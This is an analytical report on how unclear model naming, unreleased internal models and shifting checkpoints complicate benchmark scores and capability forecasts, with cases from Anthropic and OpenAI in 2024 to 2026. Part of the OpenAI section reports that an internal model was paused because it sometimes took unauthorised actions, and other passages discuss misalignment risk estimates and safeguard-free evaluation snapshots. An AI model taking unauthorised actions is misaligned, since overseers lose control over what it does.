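| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The test would have missed a gap smaller than about four to six points in any one model, but the average over all eight is more informative, and on average the reported scores are less than one point higher. (The figure for Mistral Large came from an outside tester whose result the company endorsed.) The small average difference is good evidence against routine inflation on GPQA. Maverick is among the eight, so if Meta did use different models for different benchmarks, either it used the released one for GPQA or the substitute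 was about equally good at science questions.

The comparison covers one benchmark, GPQA, and one model per developer, and OpenAI's model is GPT-5, not o3. GPQA is also unlikely to reveal a mismatch, because scores on multiple-choice questions depend little on the scaffold and not at all on whether voters like the formatting. A matching score does not prove that the developer tested the weights it released, since different models can score alike, as GPT-4's base and RLHF versions did on multiple-choice exams.

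## 2024 to 2026: Anthropic's names and its unreleased models

In June 2024 Anthropic released a mid-sized model called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on 22 October it released a different one under the same name. Programmers could tell them apart by the dates in their identifiers, claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 and claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Anthropic reported 33.4% for the June model and 49.0% for the October one. If a paper gives only the name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", it could refer to either model. Many users called the October model Claude 3.6, and Anthropic named the next version Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

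Anthropic said in June 2024 that it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, later that year. It never did, and the next Opus it released was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus and used it to improve 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the next month that no larger model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. But Anthropic had released two models under that name, in June and October 2024. Amodei wrote that Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the June model better. SemiAnalysis may have meant the October model, and it is unclear whether Amodei's denial covers that one.

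### "Capybara" and "Mythos"

In March 2026 Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. Nolan (2026) described one of them, a draft announcement of a new model, in the Fortune article *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. The draft introduced the model as Claude Mythos. It also called Capybara "a new name for a new tier of model", above Opus, and elsewhere mentioned preparations to release "Claude Capybara".

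Nolan concluded that the two names appeared to refer to the same underlying model. eWeek's *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* instead described them as Anthropic's next two releases, with Capybara the larger, and said Anthropic was retiring the Opus name.

The draft supports Nolan's reading. In it, Anthropic described Mythos as by far the most powerful model it had developed, which would have been false if it also had a larger and better Capybara. Its spokesperson also referred to a single model. By the end of June, Anthropic was using the phrase "Opus- or Mythos-class models" in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, so Mythos had apparently become the name of the tier that the draft called Capybara. Anthropic also kept the Opus name, releasing Claude Opus 5 in July. It described the leaked files as early drafts, and may not have settled on a name when it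 wrote them.

### A system card for a model without general release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive cybersecurity work. It was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. In a separate risk update, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had "released to date", so even "released" can be ambiguous, since most of Anthropic's customers couldn't use the model.

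Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the card. The company had first held a 24-hour review, its first such review, to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. By default, the results in the card come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on, but Anthropic lists exceptions. Some tests for dangerous capabilities used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Some behaviours in the alignment section come from earlier snapshots, including a few problematic actions by early internal versions. Anyone who attributes those actions to Mythos Preview may be describing a version that no partner received.

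The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the card. Three of the four corrections concerned what a name or a quotation referred to:

- Anthropic fixed two mistyped model names.
- It removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that actually came from Claude Opus 4.6.
- It renamed an internal index that readers could have confused with a public one.

The index is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic calls it the AECI in later documents. Epoch AI's ECI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anyone who placed Anthropic's figure on Epoch's public chart would have been comparing the results of two different calculations. The misplaced quotation is a small error, but it shows that even a developer with complete records can attribute one model's words to another.

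### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are two configurations of one model, as are the later 5.1 versions. Anthropic released Fable to the public and Mythos only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable's extra safeguards include classifiers, programs that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or frontier AI development, as well as attempts to distil the model. When a classifier detects one in Anthropic's apps, the app sends the request to the most recent Opus model instead, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and notifies the user. In the API, this fallback isn't automatic by default.

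A benchmark score for "Fable 5" can therefore come partly from a different model. On cybersecurity tests, the classifiers trigger so often that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic. In areas where they don't trigger, it performs about as well as Mythos 5.

Between these extremes the score is a weighted average. If the classifiers trigger on a share *f* of the questions, and Mythos and Opus score *M* and *O*, then Fable scores (1 − *f*) × *M* + *f* × *O*, provided the blocked questions are about as hard as the rest. Suppose that Mythos would answer 80% of a test correctly and Opus 60%, and that the classifiers trigger on 30% of the questions:

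| What the tester runs | Score in this example |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 80% |
| Fable 5, with fallback to Opus | 74% |
| Fable 5, without fallback, counting blocked questions as wrong | 56% |
| Fable 5, with fallback to a newer Opus that scores 70% | 77% |

The fallback in the last row goes to whichever Opus is newest. If Anthropic kept to that rule when it released Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5's scores on some tests could have changed that day without any change to its weights.

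Anthropic mixed up the two names. Two days after launch, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures for three benchmarks, at least two of them coding tests. The error probably made little difference to the scores, since ordinary coding tasks should seldom trigger the classifiers. In the same update, Anthropic described a change to how Fable's safeguard against frontier AI development worked, so "Fable 5" referred to two configurations within its first two days.

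Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on configurations that the public API doesn't offer, and others on Anthropic's internal testing software or very large computing budgets. The analysis also found that similar practices are present across the industry, and that Anthropic's card gives more information on model comparisons than the OpenAI and Google cards it reviewed.

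Anthropic contradicted itself about which snapshots it had used to evaluate the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the summary of its risk findings, it wrote that all the evaluations in that section used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it wrote that several of the chemical and biological scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because the model's refusals would otherwise have lowered them. Using a helpful-only snapshot is sensible, since the evaluations are meant to show what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards, but a reader who stopped at the summary would have attributed those scores to the wrong snapshot.

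### What the risk reports cover

A model that a company uses only internally may never get a system card, but a risk report should cover it. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the third version of the company's safety policy. It considers all of Anthropic's models, "including those we run only internally".

Yet in that report Anthropic called Opus 4.6 "our most capable model and the one used most internally", in the same month that staff began using the much more capable Mythos Preview. The description could have been accurate if Anthropic finished its assessment before 24 February, or if it was counting only models already in use. One passage does call Opus 4.6 its most capable "deployed" model. Still, readers had little reason to suspect that a far stronger model was about to enter internal use, and there was later a dispute over when Anthropic had to report on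 Mythos.

Some delay is unavoidable, because a company needs time to write and review a long report. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) relied mostly on evidence up to 20 August 2025, and the company finalised it more than two months later, on 26 October. The next full report after February's came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic released Opus 5 during that 30-day gap, so a report on all the company's models left out one that had been on sale for three weeks. The omission probably didn't affect the main conclusions, because in the Opus 5 system card Anthropic judged that model no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it called its most capable "general-access" model.

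By then Anthropic had a stronger model without general access.

### Model 1 and Model 2

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discusses two internal models that the company calls only Model 1 and Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), summarises what Anthropic disclosed about each. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to use it widely, even internally. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", though the improvement is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

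The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and "overall slightly more capable".

Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic wrote in the report that it had no current plans to release Model 2. It told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of them.

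This statement explains what kind of model Model 2 is, but not why Anthropic kept it internal. thezvi suggests that Model 2 could be too specialised for general use, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity as the reason. That is close to Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview, but for Model 2 it goes beyond what the company told Axios. The entry is labelled as AI-generated, and it may have combined two separate facts from the news, that Anthropic had raised its risk estimate and that it wasn't releasing Model 2.

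SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) calls the two models successors to Mythos 5, which is also an unwarranted assumption. Model 1 is only broadly similar to Mythos 5, and an "exploratory version" could have been trained from the same base model, or even before Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE adds that Anthropic had earlier attributed one of three security breaches during its tests to an unreleased model. That model may have been Model 1, Model 2 or another of the many exploratory versions.

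### 1.5 points or 12.5?

How far Model 2 was ahead depends on the measure. On the AECI, Anthropic's general index, its lead was 1.5 points, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it was much larger:

| Model | Research-substitution test |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

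The lead of 12.5 percentage points over Mythos 5 can't be compared directly with the 1.5 index points because the units differ, but the first looks like a substantial advance and the second like a routine update. Specialisation could explain the difference, because an index built from many benchmarks gives little weight to any one skill. A model that Anthropic had trained mainly to help its researchers could improve a lot at that work while barely moving the index. thezvi offers a similar explanation and thinks the index understates Model 2.

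The two Mythos models' scores are a reason for caution about the research test. Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points below Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained. Either Mythos 5 was worse at this kind of work or the test is noisy enough to reverse the order of two similar models. Noise of that size would explain less than half of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5, but Model 2 led Mythos Preview by only 8 points. Selection could also have inflated Model 2's score, as with Meta's 27 variants on LMArena, if Anthropic picked the model from many exploratory versions partly because it did well on this test or similar ones.

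Another possibility is that the older tests have become too easy to show improvement. Anthropic wrote that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer capture increases in its models' capabilities, and gave this as one reason it was less confident than before in one of its conclusions. According to SiliconANGLE, that conclusion was that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's progress. If some of the benchmarks behind the index have the same problem, a small gain on the index is weak evidence that Model 2 was only slightly better.

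thezvi calls Model 2 probably the best model in the world at the time. It may have been, but other developers had unreleased models too, and nobody outside these companies could compare them.

### What an outsider can conclude

The disclosures show that by 15 July 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that it considered somewhat better than anything it sold, though the difference on the general index was small. Its staff relied on that model for real work. Anthropic had also trained more models than it described, since it referred to "many" exploratory versions and the report discusses only two.

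The disclosures leave open whether Model 2 shares a base model with Mythos 5, what additional training it had, and when Anthropic finished it. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the main estimate of misalignment risk concerns harm from Mythos 5 and Model 2. Anthropic argues, in part, that its earlier models hadn't shown severe and widespread misalignment, and that the newer ones should behave similarly because it trained them in similar ways. Outside testers can look for counterexamples in Mythos 5, but they can't test the claims about Model 2 because they have only Anthropic's description of it. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the report but, thezvi notes, had not done so.

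The overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The June system card for Fable 5 could also have confused readers about the rating, because the summary mistakenly gave it as "low" while the body gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days after launch.

### Did Model 2 become Mythos 5.1?

On 1 September, 18 days after the August report, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and called them configurations of its "latest and most capable large language model". If this is literally true, the new model was either more capable than Model 2 or the same model under another name. But Anthropic may have been counting only released models, as it did explicitly when it called the pair's cybersecurity abilities the strongest "of any model we have released".

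Anthropic's statements about its plans count against the idea that the 5.1 model is just Model 2 renamed, and so, more weakly, does the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for the 5.1 model, and Model 2 was already in heavy use by 15 July. For the two to have the same weights, Anthropic would have had to train on text from June, evaluate the result and deploy it across the company in six weeks or less. That would be fast but not impossible if Anthropic continued pretraining an existing model.

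The 5.1 model more plausibly descends from Model 2, through either further training or a shared base. But in the summary of its risk findings, Anthropic compares Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 and Opus 5, not with Model 2, and doesn't link the released model to either of the internal ones. Anthropic also used Model 2 to generate training data, so a released Claude could have learned from its outputs even if the two share no weights.

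## 2026: results credited to unnamed OpenAI models

Anthropic identified Model 2 by a number, but OpenAI has published some of its most important results without giving the model behind them any name.

In July 2025, OpenAI tested an "experimental" model on the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The model worked under contest conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or tools. It solved five of the six problems, and three former medallists gave its proofs 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI had no plans to release the model in the following months, according to Cumhuriyet's *Deneysel bir OpenAI modeli matematik olimpiyatlarında altın madalya kazandı*.

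OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said that the reinforcement learning system used to train the Olympiad model had also helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that took second place in a programming contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. But one system can train models with entirely different weights, so users of ChatGPT Agent weren't necessarily using anything close to the Olympiad model. Gary Marcus asked how the model's design differed from its predecessors' and what each problem had cost, but OpenAI disclosed neither.

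### Five announcements

In 2026 OpenAI announced much harder mathematical results in much the same way. The table quotes the company's own descriptions for May, August and September. For the October manuscripts, Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* credits only OpenAI and mentions no model. For December, MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) reports that the company credited an internal model it had not yet released.

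| Date | Result | Description of the model | Link to another model | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's conjecture on how often one distance can recur among points in a plane is false | "a new general-purpose reasoning model" | The model OpenAI later paused | Its name, and whether it was an early Astra |
| 1 August | Ten long-standing problems, solved or substantially advanced | "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" | GPT-6 Astra | How much more training came before release |
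| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds | "an internal model that is significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" | "The next GPT", according to Sam Altman | Which version found the proof, and what product it became |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on open problems | None in Engadget's report | The Navier–Stokes model, in one press report | Whether one model wrote them all |
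| 4 December | The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false | An internal, unreleased model | None reported | Whether it is related to any of the others |

"General-purpose" describes what a model is for, "internal" describes who can use it, and "more capable than GPT-6 Astra" describes how good it is. Several models could fit any of these descriptions. Later in October, OpenAI released further results on waves, computational complexity and quantum field theory, which Engadget attributes only to the company's "models".

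### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI later firmly identified one of these models. On 20 July 2026, it wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that the model behind the unit-distance disproof was one it had temporarily stopped its own staff from using because the model sometimes took unauthorised actions.

Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model further, partly to make it better at remembering instructions during long tasks. Staff therefore got back a model with different weights from the one that had found the proof, and "the unit-distance model" could now mean either one. The May proof is evidence of the first model's mathematical ability, but the safety results after the pause concern the second model's behaviour, so a profile that combines them may describe a model that OpenAI never had.

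It isn't entirely clear whether OpenAI restored only the model it had paused. It wrote that it had restored limited access to "models with long-horizon capabilities", which could mean the retrained model alone or that model and others. OpenAI didn't date the pause, but staff had been using the restored models for several weeks by 20 July.

The original announcement is similarly imprecise. OpenAI (2026) wrote that, after verifying the proof, it measured the success rate of "our models" on the problem with different amounts of computation. If these included models other than the one that found the proof, not all of the success rates are for that model.

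*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's August announcement, calls the unit-distance model from May "an unreleased model" and, in the next paragraph, credits the new results to "an internal version of Astra". This is weak evidence that the May model was not an early version of Astra, since the announcement would have been an obvious place to mention it. It may still have been one, as OpenAI designed both to work on hard problems for a long time, or the two could be different models with a common base.

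### Sol, Terra, Luna and Astra

OpenAI's 2026 names combine a generation number with a tier. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI described Sol as the flagship, Terra as the capable lower-cost option, and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient model. Astra was added later as a tier above Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, OpenAI had not decided whether to call the model GPT-6 or something like GPT-5.7 when the name "Astra" first leaked to the press. OpenAI confirmed the name in the August announcement, so it was attached to ten mathematical results before the model had a number or a release date.

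GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. OpenAI then upgraded Sol to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference and released GPT-6.2 versions of both Astra and Sol in November, as Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* recounts. There was apparently no GPT-6.1 Astra. Sol was the flagship of GPT-5.6 but the everyday model of GPT-6.2. To see how much OpenAI's best model improved between those generations, a reader would need to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6.2 Astra, though the shared name could lead them to compare it with GPT-6.2 Sol.

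The shared name also makes it easy to treat the internal Astra and the released one as a single model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) credits the August results to "GPT-6 Astra, a new model released this week". OpenAI encouraged this reading when it wrote in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra had "already helped solve" open problems in mathematics. The two versions may have had the same weights, but the release came more than a month after the August announcement, which was enough time for more post-training.

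### The models behind the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a result to which at least three sets of weights contributed. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September it assigned groups of agents, which were running copies of the model with tools, to all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. During the work, it switched the agents to a further trained version of the internal model once that version became available. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean,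 a language in which a computer can check proofs.

OpenAI didn't specify when it switched versions, so an outsider can't tell whether the earlier version, the later one or both found the decisive steps. Training was still going on when OpenAI announced the result on 8 September, so by then the company may already have had a newer version that wasn't used for the proof.

The training that began on 28 August was probably a later stage that started from a base model OpenAI already had, which could have been the base of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had seen a "step change" in performance by 1 September, and pretraining a leading model takes far longer than four days.

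Several news outlets named the wrong model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026) credits GPT-6 Astra, then reproduces OpenAI's post on X, which credits a "next-generation model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". UNN's *ChatGPT 6 claims to have solved one of the millennium’s major mathematical* makes the same mistake. The confusion is understandable, because Astra had come out that week and wrote the Lean version of the proof. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) correctly calls the model unreleased, but gives the date its training began, 28 August, as the date the agents started. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* refers only to an advanced model that the public can't use, which is about as precise as an outsider could be.

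### Was it GPT-6.2 Astra?

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*奥特曼：攻下千禧难题的GPT，即将上线*, 2026), Altman told a conference in Abu Dhabi in early November that the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was the next-generation GPT and would be out soon. The article also credits the same model with the 722 manuscripts and the later October results. However, the confirmation it attributes to Altman concerns only Navier–Stokes, so the wider claim may be the site's own.

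The wider claim is plausible, because OpenAI would presumably use its strongest mathematical model for a large set of open problems. But the model was still in training at the time of the Navier–Stokes proof, a month before the manuscripts, so "the same model" could at most mean the same line of checkpoints.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two weeks after Altman's talk, and the timing makes it the obvious candidate for the internal model. If the internal model did share a base with GPT-6 Astra, the small increase in version number would make sense too. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it "our new frontier model for your hardest projects".

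Other evidence suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra is not the September model. "Next-generation" is an odd description of a model whose version number rose only from 6 to 6.2. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also sells for 20% less. That looks more like a cheaper and somewhat better Astra than the "significantly more capable" model of September, though a test of office tasks may not capture a gain in mathematics. OpenAI also still credited an unreleased model when it published the Poincaré papers in December. That model could have been the Navier–Stokes model, a successor, or something unrelated.

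GPT-6.2 Astra may well descend from the model that found the Navier–Stokes proof, but it is unlikely to be the same model. OpenAI continued training after the proof was finished, so a product made from the further-trained model would have different weights.

### Checking a proof without the model

None of this affects whether the theorems are true. In Lean, an author writes both the statement and the proof as code, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The word "sorry" marks a gap in a proof, and Quartz (2026) reports that it doesn't appear in the ten August proofs. A reader still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, but can do so without the model.

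A Lean proof also covers only the statement it formalises. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, by a different route from the papers. It doesn't cover the papers' further claims, such as the existence of infinitely many different exotic spheres, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*. Outside mathematicians checked the unit-distance disproof by reading it.

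A proof is much weaker evidence about the model. It shows that some system, with some amount of computation and help, produced this argument at least once. Judging the model's ability also requires knowing how often it fails. After the August results, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success, including Millennium Prize problems, but had not spent much on each. A month later OpenAI solved one, using a newer model, thousands of agents and far more computation. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the newer model contributed. The August version of Astra might also have solved it with the same resources.

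What the model was trained on is also uncertain. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related problems. OpenAI wrote that nobody accessed specific user data to solve Navier–Stokes. It thought it unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that de-identified data from the two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. The proof is equally valid either way, but how much it shows about the model's ability depends partly on the training data.

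Claims about cost are hard to check for a similar reason. OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the August solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices, which it used because Astra had no price yet. The Decoder took this figure as the total for all ten problems, which is the more natural reading, while Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each problem, which would make the total ten times higher. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent similar amounts on without finding a solution.

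OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes work in the millions of dollars, according to The Next Web. The order of magnitude is consistent with the company's other figures. The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens on the problem, which would cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $50 per million tokens. But the internal model has no price, and may cost much more or less to run than Astra.

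Accounts conflict on how independently the agents worked. 凤凰网 describes 10,000 agents working with no human direction. But OpenAI wrote in September that its researchers had assigned different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after seeing the Euler result, and passed useful ideas between groups with help from Codex, its coding tool. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. Both accounts may be partly true, because the agents could have organised themselves within a group while people directed the groups. The finished proof would look the same whether or not people had directed the agents.

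In February 2026, OpenAI used a model to attempt ten research problems in a week. Experts reviewed the outputs and asked the model to expand on some answers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called this a "chaotic sprint" whose methodology "leaves a lot to be desired", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

### GPT-6 Astra's changing scores

Having a name and a release date didn't make GPT-6 Astra's own scores easy to interpret. OpenAI published the launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies. The last column of the table shows the post as it stood on 5 September:

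| Score | First version | Republished | 4 September | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucinations (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucinations | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, exploiting recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |

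All five scores returned to their original values, which counts against the suspicion that OpenAI was permanently improving Astra's image. Some of the lasting changes also favoured a competitor. Fable 5.1's score on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. But anyone who copied the numbers that Thursday evening recorded a hallucination rate for Astra that was half the original. Astra's score on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, rose from 57.7% to 57.9%, and Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* still gives 57.7%.

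Nearly all the FrontierMath scores in OpenAI's table correspond to whole numbers of problems on a test of 41, so the changes are less dramatic than they look. Fable's fall of almost ten points probably means it solved four fewer problems.

Sol has two scores for exploiting software flaws, 11.5% and 5.5%, and OpenAI explained each of them. It told Fortune that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, which suggests that this score was too high. In a footnote to the launch post, it said that the 5.5% was too low because the benchmark limited Sol to 300 turns, a limit real customers wouldn't face. Perhaps neither number describes the Sol on sale. Astra scored 39.0%, which is a little over three times Sol's higher score and about seven times its lower one.

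The harness mattered even more on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI opened its launch post with a score of 99.9%. Forlini reports that ARC Prize confirmed that figure with a particularly powerful harness, but measured 63% with the benchmark's standard one, presumably for the same model. OpenAI wrote that its harness changes two settings to match real use more closely and doesn't specifically target the benchmark. These are probably the two API settings that OpenAI had earlier said raised GPT-5.6's score on the same test. One retains the model's earlier reasoning, and the other enables compaction, which summarises a long session so that the model can continue. Someone building a product with these settings could reasonably care more about the 99.9%, but it can't be compared with a rival's score with the standard harness.

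In the footnotes to the launch post, OpenAI also disclosed that:

- each score is the best at any reasoning effort, so one column can combine several configurations;
- "GPT-5.6 Sol" means the version in the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, and the one in ordinary ChatGPT chats is slightly different;
- some scores listed under Claude Fable come from Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

OpenAI ran the main cybersecurity tests on Astra without its production safeguards. The version customers received refuses some of the tasks on which the tested version scored 100%, such as writing a working exploit.

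OpenAI told Fortune that most scores vary by a few points with the "exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run", and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of how the available model performs. This suggests that the reported scores may come from different checkpoints, much as they did for GPT-4 in 2023. But the launch post gives only one identifier, the undated gpt-6-astra, and doesn't say which checkpoint produced each score. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card doesn't always provide such details. They found that it doesn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test, whose result halved and doubled again within about a day.

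## What unidentified models do to forecasts

Most forecasts of AI capability extrapolate from the scores of past models. Some forecasters plot the scores against dates and extend the trend line to a future date. Others plot them against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train each model, and extend the line to the amount of compute they guess future models will use. Both methods require a date or compute figure for each score, which is hard to determine without knowing which model produced the score.

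Many of the scores used in forecasts come from two series. Epoch AI calculates its Capabilities Index (ECI) from 59 benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs to complete tasks at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Forecasters usually fit a straight line to the ECI and to the logarithm of the time horizon, because time horizons grow exponentially.

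### Four dates for one model

A forecaster could date a model by the end of its training, its first use inside the company, its announcement or its general release. Outsiders rarely know the first two dates.

Suppose a developer's models improve by 15 points a year, measured by when training ends. The developer releases one model six months after training it. It finishes training the next model a year after it finished training the first, and releases that one three months later.

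| | Training ends | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 January 2025 | 1 July 2025 | 100 |
| Second model | 1 January 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 115 |

The models' release dates are nine months apart. A gain of 15 points in nine months is 20 points a year, so a forecaster who plots release dates overestimates the growth rate by a third. If the delay had instead grown from three months to six, the releases would be 15 months apart and the forecaster would estimate 12 points a year.

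A constant delay doesn't change the slope, because it moves every point by the same amount. But it makes the line understate what developers already have. If the delay is six months, the line's value for today is 7.5 points below that of a model finishing training today.

Some real delays are known, at least in part:

| Model | Training finished | First known use | Announced | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
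| GPT-4 | August 2022 (pretraining) | August 2022, by outside testers | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| o3, December version | Unknown | Unknown | 20 December 2024 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | 24 February 2026, by staff | 7 April 2026 | Never |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | By 15 July 2026, by staff | 14 August 2026 | Not by early November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | By 1 August 2026 | 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 |

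Nearly all these dates come from the developers' own announcements and safety documents, but the date Model 2 finished training comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also listed a Model 3, which finished training in August or September, and a Model 4, which finished in September or October. Anthropic had released none of the three models when METR published its findings on 5 November.

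By these dates, Anthropic's staff started using Model 2 either before its training ended or within about two weeks afterward. For GPT-4, the delay is seven months if the forecaster counts from the end of pretraining, but shorter if they include fine-tuning in training.

An executive's summary can be ambiguous too. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. But those four months run from the staff's first use of Mythos Preview to the public release of its successor, Fable 5.

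In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published charts of the company's models that include three unreleased ones, dated August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These dates don't match METR's list. The charts may date models by a different event than METR does. Or Anthropic may have released one of METR's three, perhaps as Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and trained another since.

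### Measuring an acceleration

Errors in dates distort growth rates most over short periods. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecasting post about Mythos Preview, converts the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on the capabilities index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from about 12 hours to 87. It counts the two months from Opus 4.6's release to Mythos Preview's announcement, which implies a doubling every three weeks. But the announcement, unlike the Opus 4.6 launch, was not a general release. If Anthropic had finished training the two models four months apart, the doubling time would be six weeks.

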